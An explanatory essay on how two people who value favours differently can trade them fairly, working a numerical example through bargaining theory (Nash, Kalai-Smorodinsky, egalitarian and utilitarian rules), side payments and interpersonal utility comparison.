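# Fair exchange of favours between parties who value costs and benefits differently

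## When an exchange of favours benefits both sides

People who live or work near each other often trade help without paying for it. One neighbour feeds another's cat in July and borrows their ladder in September. Two colleagues read each other's drafts. Countries also trade favours when each cuts pollution that drifts over the other's border. Economists and sociologists study these arrangements as favour exchange or social exchange, and philosophers usually discuss them as reciprocity, the norm that people should return good for good.

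People usually differ in how much they give up to do a favour and how much they gain from receiving one. A retired teacher gives up little by babysitting for an evening, while a junior doctor gives up her only free night, and a lift to the airport is worth more to someone who has no car. Without such differences, the terms would be easy to set, at one favour for one. Aristotle saw this difficulty in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he criticised the Pythagorean view that justice is simply getting back what one has done to others, then gave a formula for proportionate return. Modern work is largely about what the proportion should be and how to get people to stick to it.

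A favour is any action that costs the giver something and benefits the receiver. In a simple example, Ana and Ben can each do up to 10 favours a month for the other. Giving a favour costs Ana 2, and receiving one is worth 4 to her. Giving a favour costs Ben 1, and receiving one is worth 6 to him. For simplicity, these values are the same for every favour.

### Two people, two scales

Ana's and Ben's numbers are on separate scales. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which founded the modern theory of bargaining, follows John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in deriving such numbers from each person's own choices between gambles, without reference to anyone else's. Ana's 2 and 4 then mean that she would be only just willing to do a favour for certain in return for an even chance of receiving one. Ben's 1 and 6 mean that he would be only just willing to do so for a one-in-six chance.

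If Ana multiplied both of her numbers by 100, she would make the same choices, so the size of her unit is arbitrary. Nash set the zero of each person's scale at the outcome without cooperation and let the unit be any size. Economists call what each party gets without an agreement the disagreement point. For Ana and Ben, it is a month with no favours, worth 0 to each. A person's gain over no exchange is the benefits she receives minus the costs she bears.

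Ana's 4 is smaller than Ben's 6, but that doesn't mean she gets less out of a favour than he does. That claim would be an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one party's gain or loss is larger than another's, which requires a common scale. Economists have long disagreed about whether such judgements make sense. Kenneth Arrow held that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Amartya Sen argued that someone who ranks outcomes for a whole society may be justified in using comparable measures of welfare as well as people's preferences. What counts as a fair exchange often depends on who is right, but whether an exchange can benefit both Ana and Ben does not.

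### The rates at which both gain

Suppose that in one month Ana gives x favours and Ben gives y. Their gains are:

- Ana: 4y − 2x
- Ben: 6x − y

The rate of exchange, y/x, is the number of favours Ben gives for each favour of Ana's. Ana benefits when 4y is more than 2x, so when y/x is above 0.5. Ben benefits when y is less than 6x, so when y/x is below 6. Any rate between 0.5 and 6 therefore leaves both of them better off than no exchange. For example, if Ben gives nine favours and Ana gives three, the rate is 3, and she gains 30 while he gains 9. If Ben gives two and Ana gives eight, the rate is 0.25, and he gains 46 but she loses 8.

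The same steps work for any numbers. Let giving cost Ana c and receiving be worth b to her, and let C and B be Ben's cost and benefit. Ana gains when by > cx, so the rate has to be above c/b. Ben gains when Bx > Cy, so the rate has to be below B/C. A rate that suits both exists exactly when c/b is smaller than B/C, and multiplying out gives the condition

b × B > c × C.

The product of the two benefits must exceed the product of the two costs. For Ana and Ben that is 24 against 2.

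The condition survives any change of units, because each person supplies one number to each side. If Ben measures everything in units a hundredth of the size, giving costs him 100 and receiving is worth 600. The left side becomes 2,400 and the right side 200, both a hundred times larger, so the inequality still holds. We can therefore tell that Ana and Ben can both gain without deciding whether a favour means more to her or to him.

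Dividing by the costs puts the condition in terms of benefit-cost ratios. A person's benefit-cost ratio is what receiving a favour is worth to her, divided by what giving one costs her. Ana's is 2 and Ben's is 6. Both can gain when the product of the two ratios is above 1, and here it is 12. For example, suppose Ben does Ana a favour, at a cost to him of 1. The favour is worth 4 to her, which equals her cost of doing two favours for him, and those two are worth 12 to him. If she does slightly less than two favours in return, both gain. The product also measures how much room they have to bargain, since the highest acceptable rate (6) is twelve times the lowest (0.5).

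Vogt and Weesie (2004), in *Social Support among Heterogeneous Partners*, prefer the ratio for the same reason: the unit cancels, so one can compare Ana's ratio with Ben's without comparing their utilities. In their model, two people need help at random moments, and each can help only when the other is in need. They assume that both ratios are above 1, which guarantees that some rate of exchange benefits both, but the rate that results when both always help may not. Suppose Ben needs help nine times for each time that Ana does, and both always help. Then Ana receives one favour for every nine she gives, and she loses overall. Vogt and Weesie note in a footnote that both can always gain from some arrangement in which one person always helps and the other helps only some of the time. In this case, Ana gains as long as she answers fewer than two in nine of Ben's requests. If she answers one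 in nine, she gains 2 and Ben gains 5 for each favour he does her.

An exchange can benefit both sides even if one side's ratio of benefit to cost is below 1. If receiving a favour were worth only 1 to Ana and giving one still cost her 2, her ratio would be 0.5 and she would never swap one for one. But Ben's ratio of 6 more than makes up for hers, so both still gain if he does three favours for each of hers.

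Ana and Ben can agree on a rate in the range and still trade too little. At five favours each, Ana gains 10 and Ben gains 25. At ten each, they gain 20 and 50. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make one party better off without making the other worse off, so five each is not efficient. As long as both can give more favours, they can trade more at the same rate and both gain, so in every efficient outcome at least one of them gives all ten. Pareto efficiency is a weak standard, however. If Ben gives ten favours and gets none, the outcome is still efficient, because any change that helped him would hurt Ana.

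With real favours, the tenth lift to the airport is usually worth less than the first. In *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, Elliott and Golub (2019) prove a version of the condition that allows for this and for any number of parties. Their opening example is three towns that pollute one another's air and water. They take each party's benefit-cost ratio for the next small amount of help from each of the others and arrange these ratios in a matrix. When no one is contributing yet, a mutual improvement exists exactly when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue measures how much the matrix can scale up a list of contributions when it turns them into returns. With two parties, it is the square root of the product of their ratios, so about 3.46 for Ana and Ben. If benefits shrink as favours accumulate, further favours can benefit both of them until the product for the next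 favour falls to 1. Elliott and Golub also show that the result holds under any relabelling of a person's utility that keeps the order of outcomes, not just a change of units.

### Wasteful favours as payment

The product condition implies that both people can gain from an exchange even when one of the favours costs more than it is worth. Suppose now that Ana's and Ben's costs and benefits are on a shared scale, such as the euros that each would pay. A favour from Ana costs her 5 and is worth only 4 to Ben, while a favour from Ben costs him 1 and is worth 10 to Ana. Each favour Ana does for Ben leaves the pair 1 worse off in total. Both can still gain, because the benefits multiply to 40 and the costs to 5. If they swap one for one, Ana gains 5 and Ben gains 3. Ana's favour is needed because Ben won't help for nothing and she has nothing else to offer him.

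Ana and Ben could both gain more if she paid him for his favour instead of doing him one in return. If she pays €4.50, she gains 5.5 and he gains 3.5. Any price between €4 and €5 leaves both better off than the swap. A transfer like this, of money or another divisible good that both parties value, is called a side payment.

In Nash's own example of barter, Bill and Jack have goods to trade but no money. Under Nash's rule for choosing a bargain, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. *From Bilateral Barter to Money Exchange* (Weiß and Helmedag, 2007) works through the arithmetic of this neglected example. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a total of 17. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so the total would be 18 if Bill kept it, but Jack would then gain only 4. Bill gives up the ball to compensate Jack. The whip and the bat also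 compensate Jack, but without reducing the total, because each is worth 2 to either man. If they had money, Bill could give Jack just the book and 5.5 in cash for the same three items. Bill would then gain 12.5 and Jack 5.5, which is better for both. But Weiß and Helmedag point out that if the introduction of money led them to split the 18 equally, Bill would gain only 9, so he might prefer barter.

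Calling a favour wasteful here assumes that Ana's and Ben's numbers are on the same scale. Nash described the units in his table as arbitrary. If we halve Ana's numbers, so that giving costs her 2.5 and receiving is worth 5, her favour seems to create value, although she would still make all the same choices. "Waste" has a definite meaning if Ana can pay Ben instead, because she would rather pay €4.50 than do the favour, and he would rather have the €4.50 than the favour.

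The essay *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an extreme example. Two people divide 100 tokens, which one can cash for a penny each and the other for $10 million each. Bargaining rules that ignore units give each person half the tokens, because they make no distinction between having a billion times more at stake and expressing the same stakes in bigger numbers. With side payments, the second person can take every token, collect $1 billion and pay the first a share. According to the essay, the payment both raises the total and provides the common scale that was missing.

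One reader objected that utility is private and incomparable for every agent we know of. Another doubted that half a billion dollars is the fair share for someone who could have made at most a dollar alone. The author answered the first objection by noting that offers to buy and sell show how much people value things, but granted that this works only when everyone has enough money to back their preferences. This limit matters a good deal outside the example, because a rich neighbour may offer €50 to avoid a chore that a poor neighbour, who dislikes it more, would pay only €5 to escape.

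### Four meanings of a fair exchange

With the original numbers and no money, Ana and Ben can settle on any rate between 0.5 and 6. In *Distributional Preferences, Reciprocity-Like Behavior, and Efficiency in Bilateral Exchange*, Benjamin (2013) calls the set of outcomes that a person considers fair a "fairness rule", and he allows for rules under which the two sides end up with unequal amounts. For instance, a worker may regard the going market wage as fair, whatever the employer makes from it. Ana and Ben could use at least four everyday ideas to decide which rate is fair.

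The simplest is equal numbers: one favour for one favour.

Another is equal cost, where each makes the same sacrifice. People seem drawn to this. *Effort-based decision making in joint action* (Székely, Butterfill and Michael, 2024) describes a key finding of recent research: people frequently adjust their own effort to match what a task costs their partner. For Ana and Ben, equal cost means 2x = y, a rate of 2.

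The two parties could instead aim for equal gains. Setting 4y − 2x equal to 6x − y gives 5y = 8x, so the rate y/x is 1.6.

Ana and Ben could also compare their returns on cost. A party's return on cost is the total benefit it receives from the exchange divided by the total cost it bears, which is 4y/2x for Ana and 6x/y for Ben. The two returns are equal when the rate is the square root of 3, about 1.73, and each party's benefit is then about 3.46 times its cost.

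The table shows the monthly result of each idea when Ben does his full ten favours. Ben gives at least as much as Ana in all four cases. Fractions of a favour are averages over several months.

| Meaning of "fair" | Rate | Ana gives | Ben gives | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Equal gain | 1.6 | 6.25 | 10 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Equal return on cost | 1.73 | 5.77 | 10 | 28.5 | 24.6 |
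| Equal cost | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

All four outcomes are Pareto efficient and benefit both people, so we need a further criterion to choose between them. The choice matters, at least to Ben, who gains two and a half times as much when they do equal numbers of favours as when they bear equal costs. He therefore has good reason to see "one for one" as the natural meaning of fairness, and Ana has good reason to emphasise sacrifice, though both may be sincere.

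Two of the four ideas, equal gain and equal cost, also depend on the scales. Suppose Ben measures in units a tenth of the size, so that giving costs him 10 and receiving is worth 60, but nothing else changes. Equal numbers and equal return on cost still give rates of 1 and 1.73. Equal gain now gives 4.43, and with other choices of Ben's unit it can give any rate between 0.5 and 6. Equal cost gives 0.2, so Ana does five favours for each of Ben's, at a loss to herself. Equal gain and equal cost are therefore meaningful only if the two people have already agreed on how to compare their costs and benefits. Even on a shared scale, equal cost can leave someone worse off if some favours are wasteful. In the example with euros, Ben would do five favours, at a cost of 5, in return for a single favour worth 4 to him.

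Equal return on cost is more reliable, because it benefits both sides whenever any rates do. Elliott and Golub prove that from any starting point, there is exactly one set of proportions in which everyone can increase their help and get the same benefit per unit of cost. They also prove that this shared ratio is the largest eigenvalue, the 3.46 given earlier. Trading favours one for one does not depend on units of measurement, but it makes the exchange a loss for anyone who values a favour received less than the trouble of giving one.

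But that point is more about convenience than justice. A ratio doesn't measure the size of a gain. Suppose Ana and Ben agreed on a common scale, and on it Ana's numbers stayed at 2 and 4 while Ben's were 100 and 600 instead of 1 and 6. Equal return on cost would still set the rate at 1.73. Ana would gain about 28 a month and Ben about 2,460, and she could reasonably ask why getting the same multiple should satisfy her.

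### What the model leaves out

Ana and Ben still need a way to pick one rate from the range. If they bargain over it, the result may depend more on patience or the threat of walking away than on any of the four ideas.

They also need to know each other's costs and benefits, and each has a motive to misstate them. If they have agreed on equal return on cost, and Ana claims that a favour costs her 4 when it costs her 2, the rate rises from 1.73 to 2.45. Her true gain rises from 28.5 to about 31.8 a month, and Ben's falls from 24.6 to about 14.5. Costs also change from day to day, which makes the claims harder to check. *Favor Exchange with Private Costs* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2024) describes an experiment on a repeated exchange in which the cost of a favour could be high or low and only the giver knew which. Helping was efficient only when the cost was low. In such a setting, a partner who is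 refused can't tell whether the cost was high that day or the giver was unwilling to help even at a low cost.

People rarely exchange favours at the same moment, so whoever receives first already has what she wanted when her turn to help comes. Vogt and Weesie show that if there is only one round and no way to make a binding promise, the only stable outcome among self-interested people is that nobody helps. Benjamin starts from the same observation and asks when concern for the other person could be enough to change that outcome. Without such concern, a contract or the prospect of needing each other again, Ana and Ben won't exchange favours, even though both would gain. Once Ben has driven Ana to the airport, returning the favour would cost her 2 and bring her nothing. Ben expects this, so he doesn't offer the lift.

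## How bargaining theory and social choice pick a fair rate

Bargaining theory offers several rules for choosing one deal from those that would benefit both sides. For Ana and Ben, the best-known rules give rates from 1 to 1.6. Following Nash, economists usually list a few properties that a good rule should have, called axioms, and then prove that only one rule has them all.

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes two ways to read a bargaining rule. Nash meant his rule to describe the deal that rational bargainers would reach. One can also read a rule as advice, of the kind an arbitrator might give. An axiom that plausibly describes hard bargaining may still be a poor guide to fairness.

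### The set of possible gains

On a graph with Ana's monthly gain along the bottom and Ben's up the side, every combination of favours is a point. The possible points fill a four-sided shape with these corners:

| Ana gives | Ben gives | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | −20 | 60 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 0 | 10 | 40 | −10 |

The Pareto frontier, the line of efficient outcomes, consists of the two edges that meet at (20, 50). Along the upper edge, Ana gives ten favours and Ben gives from zero to ten. Each favour he adds costs him 1 and brings her 4. Along the right-hand edge, Ben gives ten favours and Ana gives from ten down to zero. Each favour she drops saves her 2 and costs him 6.

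At either end of the frontier, one of them would be better off with no exchange. The part both would accept runs from (0, 55), where Ben gives five favours for Ana's ten, to (36.7, 0), where Ana gives 1.67 for Ben's ten. These endpoints correspond to the limiting rates of 0.5 and 6. Ana can therefore gain at most 36.7 from a deal Ben would accept, and Ben can gain at most 55 from a deal Ana would accept.

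### The Nash solution

Nash's rule is to choose the deal with the largest product of gains. For Ana and Ben, who give x and y favours respectively, that means maximising (4y − 2x) × (6x − y). The answer is ten each, where the product is 20 × 50 = 1,000. The product falls to 22 × 44 = 968 if only Ana drops to nine, and to 16 × 51 = 816 if only Ben does.

Nash used four axioms:

- Efficiency: no other deal would be better for both.
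- Symmetry: if the set of possible gains looks the same from both sides, the two people gain equally. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit in which we measure one person's utility does not change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if two people would choose a deal from a large set, and some of the other options disappear, they still choose it.

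He proved that only the product rule satisfies all four, and the proof for Ana and Ben is short. Dividing Ana's gains by 20 and Ben's by 50 turns the gains from ten favours each into (1, 1). The ends of the frontier become (−1, 1.2) and (2, −0.2), and the two gains never add up to more than 2. If Ana and Ben had a larger, symmetric set to choose from, which also included other pairs of gains that add up to 2 or less, they would choose (1, 1) by symmetry and efficiency. Removing the pairs they can't really reach leaves (1, 1) available, so by independence it is also the choice from the real set. Scale invariance then lets us return to the original units.

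The rate is one for one here because of the monthly limits, not because the rule requires equal numbers of favours. If Ben could do 20 favours a month, the product would be largest if he did all 20 in return for Ana's ten. A weighted version of the rule, for people with unequal bargaining power, raises each person's gain to the power of their weight before multiplying. If the weights add up to 1, Ana and Ben still do ten favours each as long as Ana's weight is between about 0.09 and 0.55.

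Critics have mostly attacked the independence axiom. Suppose Ana's favours are shifts at a nursery that requires everyone to work at least five a month. The most she could gain from a deal with Ben falls from 36.7 to 30, so she has less to hold out for, but the Nash solution is still ten each. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) makes the general complaint that the axiom keeps the choice fixed even when losing options greatly changes the balance of bargaining power.

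Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, defends the Nash solution without the independence axiom. He uses a principle of justice from Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen, under which a deal is unacceptable if another would give both people more, either as it stands or with their gains swapped. In the original units, trading 6.25 favours for ten gave Ana and Ben equal gains. If Ben's numbers are multiplied by 0.6, Ana gains 27.5 and Ben 16.5. Ten favours each would give them 20 and 30, or 30 and 20 when swapped. Both would then gain more than under the first deal, so the first deal fails the test on this scale. Mariotti shows that if a rule must also be scale invariant, only the Nash solution passes. It passes because a swapped deal can beat another for both people only if its product of gains is larger, and no deal has a larger product than Nash's. This is a good reply to the objection about independence,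 but only for people who accept that the units are arbitrary.

Another problem is that the numbers come from choices between gambles, so someone who dislikes risk has different numbers from someone who doesn't, even if the two want the same things. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating with the European Union over the tariff it will charge during accession. If neither side minds risk, the Nash solution is a tariff halfway along the range. In one worked case, making the country more averse to risk lowers the tariff to a third of the way along the range, which is worse for the country. This is believable as a forecast, since a nervous negotiator gives way sooner. Kıbrıs also reports that two very patient people who take turns making offers end up at the Nash solution, which supports the forecast. As a way to set a fair rate, however, it could require Ana to do more babysitting just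 because she dislikes risk, which is a strange reason for her to owe more.

### Kalai-Smorodinsky and relative concession

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Kalai and Smorodinsky kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with individual monotonicity, and proved that these four axioms lead to a different rule. Under individual monotonicity, if new options appear and the other person's best possible gain stays the same, you should not end up worse off.

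The Nash solution breaks this axiom. Suppose Ana and Ben share one car, which is available for 25 hours a month. Each of Ana's favours takes two hours of driving and each of Ben's takes one, so they can't do ten favours each, which would take 30 hours. Within the limit, the product of their gains is largest when Ana does 7.5 favours and Ben does ten, which gives her a gain of 25 and him 35. If they then get a second car, the limit disappears and the Nash solution moves to ten favours each. Ana's gain falls from 25 to 20, even though the second car only added options and left each person's best possible gain unchanged.

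Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each person the same fraction of the best gain open to them, and makes that fraction as large as possible. For Ana and Ben, the condition is

(4y − 2x) / 36.7 = (6x − y) / 55.

When Ben gives ten favours, this makes x equal to 7.78. Ana gains 24.4 and Ben gains 36.7, each two-thirds of the most that person could gain. In the story of the two cars, the arrival of the second car raises Ana's gain from 23.9 to 24.4 and Ben's from 35.9 to 36.7.

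In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) reached the same result for two people by thinking about concessions. Each person begins by claiming as much as possible and then gives ground. A person's relative concession is the fraction of her claimed gain that she gives up. Gauthier's principle, minimax relative concession, is to make the largest such fraction as small as possible. At ten favours each, Ana gives up 45 per cent of her claim and Ben only 9 per cent. If Ana gives 7.78 favours instead, each gives up a third, and any other deal would make one of them give up more. With three or more people, Gauthier's principle and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule can differ (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*).

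A weakness of this approach is that it depends on outcomes nobody expects. Ana's best case is one in which Ben gains nothing. When the nursery's minimum of five shifts rules that case out, the number of favours she gives rises from 7.78 to 8.62, although no one was proposing that she give fewer than five. Kalai and Smorodinsky would say that her prospects have got worse, and on Gauthier's account that matters because a rational person would start by claiming their best case. That seems right for two people haggling, but it's less clear why two friends who want to be fair should care what each could have extracted from the other. Gauthier thought that rational bargaining and justice coincide, but he also limited the position people may bargain from. His Lockean proviso says that nobody may start with an advantage gained by making others worse off, unless that was the only way to avoid becoming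 worse off themselves, so threats don't count.

### Equal gains and the largest total

The egalitarian rule makes both gains equal and as large as possible, which again gives Ana and Ben 27.5 each. According to Kıbrıs, Ehud Kalai showed in 1977 that it is the only rule with four properties. Two are symmetry and a weak form of efficiency. The third is that adding a constant to all of one person's utilities, including the one at the disagreement point, doesn't change which deal the rule picks. The fourth is strong monotonicity, which means that nobody loses when the set of options grows.

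The proof relies mainly on strong monotonicity. Suppose Ana and Ben first have a smaller, symmetric set of options, in which 27.5 each is the best they can do together. By symmetry and efficiency, they choose it. When their other options are restored, strong monotonicity requires that neither loses, so each must still get at least 27.5. On this frontier, neither can get more than 27.5 without pushing the other below it, so both still get exactly 27.5.

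Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended the approach to games in which smaller groups of players can also cooperate on their own. They found that, given some other weak axioms, only the egalitarian rules ensure that no member of a group loses when that group can achieve more. These rules may weight people differently. According to the Stanford notes, the economist Ken Binmore proved that the weighted form matches Aristotle's principle of distributive justice in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, under which shares are proportional to what each person deserves by a separate standard.

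One objection to the egalitarian rule is that it can reduce the total gain. If the original numbers are on a common scale, moving from ten favours each to the equal-gain deal means Ben loses 22.5 while Ana gains only 7.5. However, an unequal deal can give people a reason to hide good opportunities. Ana might not mention her sister's spare car under the Nash solution, but she would gain nothing by hiding it under the egalitarian rule. This is an advantage when people can't check on each other. A more basic objection is that the rule makes no sense without a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) reports that many philosophers think choosing one scale as the right one builds moral judgements into the numbers.

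The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the gains. It follows from the requirement that a change is an improvement whenever one person gains more than the other loses. Each favour from Ana costs her 2 and brings Ben 6, so it adds 4 to the sum, and each of Ben's adds 3. The rule therefore has them do ten each, for a total of 70, as under the Nash solution.

That agreement is a coincidence of the units chosen, and maximising the sum protects neither party. Kıbrıs notes that the rule ignores the disagreement point and so can leave someone worse off than with no deal, although one can restrict it to deals that both would accept. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out that anyone who reports bigger numbers also gets more weight. Relative utilitarianism removes this advantage by measuring each person's gain as a fraction of their best possible gain, then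 adding the fractions. At ten favours each, the fractions are 0.55 and 0.91, for a total of 1.45, which is the most that Ana and Ben can reach. Peitler, an economist at the University of Vienna, argues for this version over both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, because under it people can never gain or lose by randomising over their actions. However, a person could still end up with very little if the other's fraction rises enough to make up for it.

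### Equal return on cost

The remaining rule, equal return on cost, resembles the equity principle that psychologists test in experiments. We can derive its rate directly from the model. As before, b and c are Ana's benefit and cost per favour, and B and C are Ben's. Ana receives by and bears cx, while Ben receives Bx and bears Cy. Setting the two returns equal gives

by / cx = Bx / Cy,

and therefore

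(y/x)² = (c/b) × (B/C).

The rate is the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the lowest and highest acceptable rates, c/b and B/C. For Ana and Ben, it is √(0.5 × 6), or about 1.73. This is about 3.46 times the lowest acceptable rate, and the highest is 3.46 times this rate. That multiple, √(bB/cC), is also the benefit each person receives per unit of cost.

The table compares all six results in the original units.

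| Rule | Ana gives | Ben gives | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Utilitarian | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 7.78 | 10 | 24.4 | 36.7 |
| Egalitarian | 6.25 | 10 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Equal return on cost | 5.77 | 10 | 28.5 | 24.6 |
| Equal cost | 5 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Equal return on cost differs from the bargaining rules in the information it uses. Kıbrıs notes that all the bargaining rules in the survey use only the possible gains and the disagreement point, so they treat any two negotiations with the same gains alike. To work out a return on cost, we also need to know the benefit and the cost that make up each gain. But we need to know less about Ana and Ben themselves. It's enough to know that Ana wants at least half a favour back for each one she does, and that Ben would do up to six for each one he receives.

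### Changing Ben's units

Dividing both of Ben's numbers by ten makes giving a favour cost him 0.1 and receiving one worth 0.6, but it changes none of his choices.

| Rule | Favours before (Ana, Ben) | Favours after (Ana, Ben) | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | None |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 7.78, 10 | 7.78, 10 | None |
| Equal return on cost | 5.77, 10 | 5.77, 10 | None |
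| Egalitarian | 6.25, 10 | 10, 6.34 | Size of gains |
| Utilitarian | 10, 10 | 0, 10 | Size of gains and losses |
| Equal cost | 5, 10 | 0.5, 10 | Size of costs |

Under the egalitarian rule, Ana now gives all ten favours and Ben only 6.34, because in the new units it takes many more favours to give him a gain as large as hers. The utilitarian rule is worse for Ben, who gives ten favours and receives none. A favour from Ana would lower the total because it costs her 2 and brings him only 0.6, while each of his raises it because it costs him 0.1 and brings her 4. If we allow only deals in which neither loses, Ana gives him 1.67 favours, just enough to cover his costs, and keeps the whole gain.

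Nothing Ben does could show which set of numbers is right, so anyone using the egalitarian or utilitarian rule has to get the comparison from somewhere else. Social choice theorists, who study how to turn individual preferences or well-being into a judgement for a group, have worked out how much comparison different rules need.

Arrow's framework uses only each person's ranking of the options, so it cannot compare how much different people gain or lose. The options can be election candidates or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, whole states of society, such as distributions of income and labour. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, it compares any two options only by how people rank those two, and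 no single person always gets their way.

Bargaining has a similar result, which Kıbrıs attributes to Lloyd Shapley in 1969. It concerns rules for two people that use only each person's ranking of the possible gains. The only such rules that work are those that give one person everything and the rule of never agreeing. We can relabel both people's utilities, without changing either ranking, so that the frontier stays the same but every deal between its two ends moves along it. A rule that picked one of these deals would have to pick the same deal again, because the rankings haven't changed, and also the same point on the frontier, because the frontier hasn't changed. It can't do both, because the deal is now at a different point. Nash avoided this problem by using preferences over gambles, which determine how large one of Ana's gains is compared with another. He still didn't need to compare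 her gains with Ben's.

The alternative is to allow comparisons. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that earlier writers had concentrated on two extremes, in which people's welfare was either fully comparable or not comparable at all. For Ana and Ben, a rough comparison can be enough. Suppose we multiply Ben's numbers by a factor k to put them on Ana's scale. Ten favours each gives the largest total for any k between 1/3 and 4, so the two friends could disagree about k by a factor of almost twelve and still agree on the utilitarian answer. In general, k can range from c/B to b/C. The top of that range is bB/cC times the bottom, which is the product of the two benefit-cost ratios, so the more there is to gain from an exchange, the rougher the comparison can be. The egalitarian rule requires a more precise comparison. If k could be anything from a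 half to 2, the egalitarian rate could be anything from 1.11 to 2.33.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information of this kind the most promising way out of Arrow's result. But Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, finds that even when levels and differences of well-being are comparable, the possible rules cannot address a range of questions about distribution.

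The rules that compare people are also linked to those that don't. If we multiply Ben's numbers by 0.4, ten favours each gives both people a gain of 20, and on that scale the deal has both equal gains and the largest total. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, credits John Harsanyi with showing that such a scale always exists and that the deal that meets both standards is the Nash solution. The paper also cites a theorem about rules for two people that don't depend on units and that change smoothly with the options. By this theorem, the Nash solution is the only such rule that always gives each person at least the smaller of their egalitarian and utilitarian gains. Someone who refuses to compare Ana with Ben can therefore still respect both ideals to some extent by choosing the Nash solution.

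### Need

Rules that ignore the units in which each person measures value also seem to ignore need. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky deals, like equal return on cost, stay the same even if everything at stake matters a hundred times more to Ben than to Ana. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's award makes a related criticism of the older theory of social choice, that economists who avoided comparisons between people could not say anything worthwhile about inequality.

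The best reply, from Rachmilevitch, is that scale invariance can itself be a principle of justice. If two people divide a pie, one person's share should not depend on how intensely the other wants it, and neither should take advantage of the other's low willingness to pay. This is convincing when the two people differ in enthusiasm. Ben shouldn't have to do more of the chores because he is easygoing and Ana is passionate about everything. The argument is much less convincing if Ben needs lifts to hospital and Ana wants help with her garden.

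But switching to the egalitarian rule doesn't solve the problem. If we return to the original numbers but Ben falls ill, each favour he receives might be worth 24 to him instead of 6. The table shows how many favours he gets from Ana in return for his ten.

| Rule | Before illness | After illness |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 10 | 10 |
| Utilitarian | 10 | 10 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 7.78 | 6.94 |
| Egalitarian | 6.25 | 1.92 |
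| Equal return on cost | 5.77 | 2.89 |

Under three of the five rules, he gets less help when he needs it more. The help he gets falls most under the egalitarian rule, because he now needs fewer favours to gain as much as Ana does. All of these rules deal with gains from the exchange, and a person in great need can gain a lot from a little help while still being badly off.

To respond to need, we have to compare how well off people are, not only how much they gain. According to *Sen, Amartya K. (1933–)*, Sen showed that wider information about well-being, such as comparable levels, allows rules like maximin, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Suppose the favours have their original values and that, without any exchange, Ana's well-being is 100 and Ben's is 0 on a common scale. Under maximin, Ana gives ten favours and Ben gives none, which leaves her at 80 and him at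 60. A good friend may well do this, but it's a gift, not an exchange. A fair rate between Ana and Ben can't also make up for everything that was unequal before they met.

### Adding side payments

Money changes most of these answers. Suppose the original numbers are in euros and both people have cash to spare. Ten favours each still creates the most value, €70 in total. Ben can now transfer some of his gain to Ana euro for euro, so the frontier becomes a straight line along which the two gains add up to €70. The Nash rule gives €35 each, because that split maximises the product of the gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the same split because each person could gain at most €70, and the egalitarian rule does so by definition. Under all three rules, they do ten favours each and Ben pays Ana €15. The utilitarian rule gives the same favours but leaves the payment open.

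Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) note in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position* that every well-known bargaining rule gives the same answer when two people who don't mind risk divide a fixed sum of money. Each person receives what they would have had without a deal, plus half of what is left after both of those amounts are subtracted from the sum. Nash had already found that bargainers make equal profits when money is a good enough measure of what they want, which requires an extra euro to be worth about the same to a person however the deal turns out.

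Both also need enough cash. If Ben has only €5 to spare, the Nash solution has him pay all of it, so Ana gains €25 and Ben €45. Ben may also prefer a deal without payments, because paying €15 leaves him €15 worse off, and Ana €15 better off, than the Nash solution without payments. Both gain €7.50 more than they would in the egalitarian deal without payments.

With money, a one-sided arrangement can also be fair. Suppose Ben's smaller numbers are his values in euros, so a favour costs him 10 cents to give and is worth 60 cents to receive. The best plan is then for Ben to do ten favours and Ana none, which left him worse off under the utilitarian rule. This time Ana pays him €20.50 for his help instead of exchanging favours, and each gains €19.50.

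Some people object to the equal split because one person may bring far more to the deal than the other. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes one person who can cash tokens for a penny and another who can cash them for $10 million. In the discussion of the paper, a reader questioned dividing the billion equally. The author replied that neither person could create the gain without the other, and that the second had the better exchange rate only by luck. If he had paid a great deal for that rate, the author added, he should get the money back before they split the rest. For Ana and Ben, this would mean that if Ben took a €20 first-aid course so that he could look after Ana's children, he should get the €20 back before they divide the gain.

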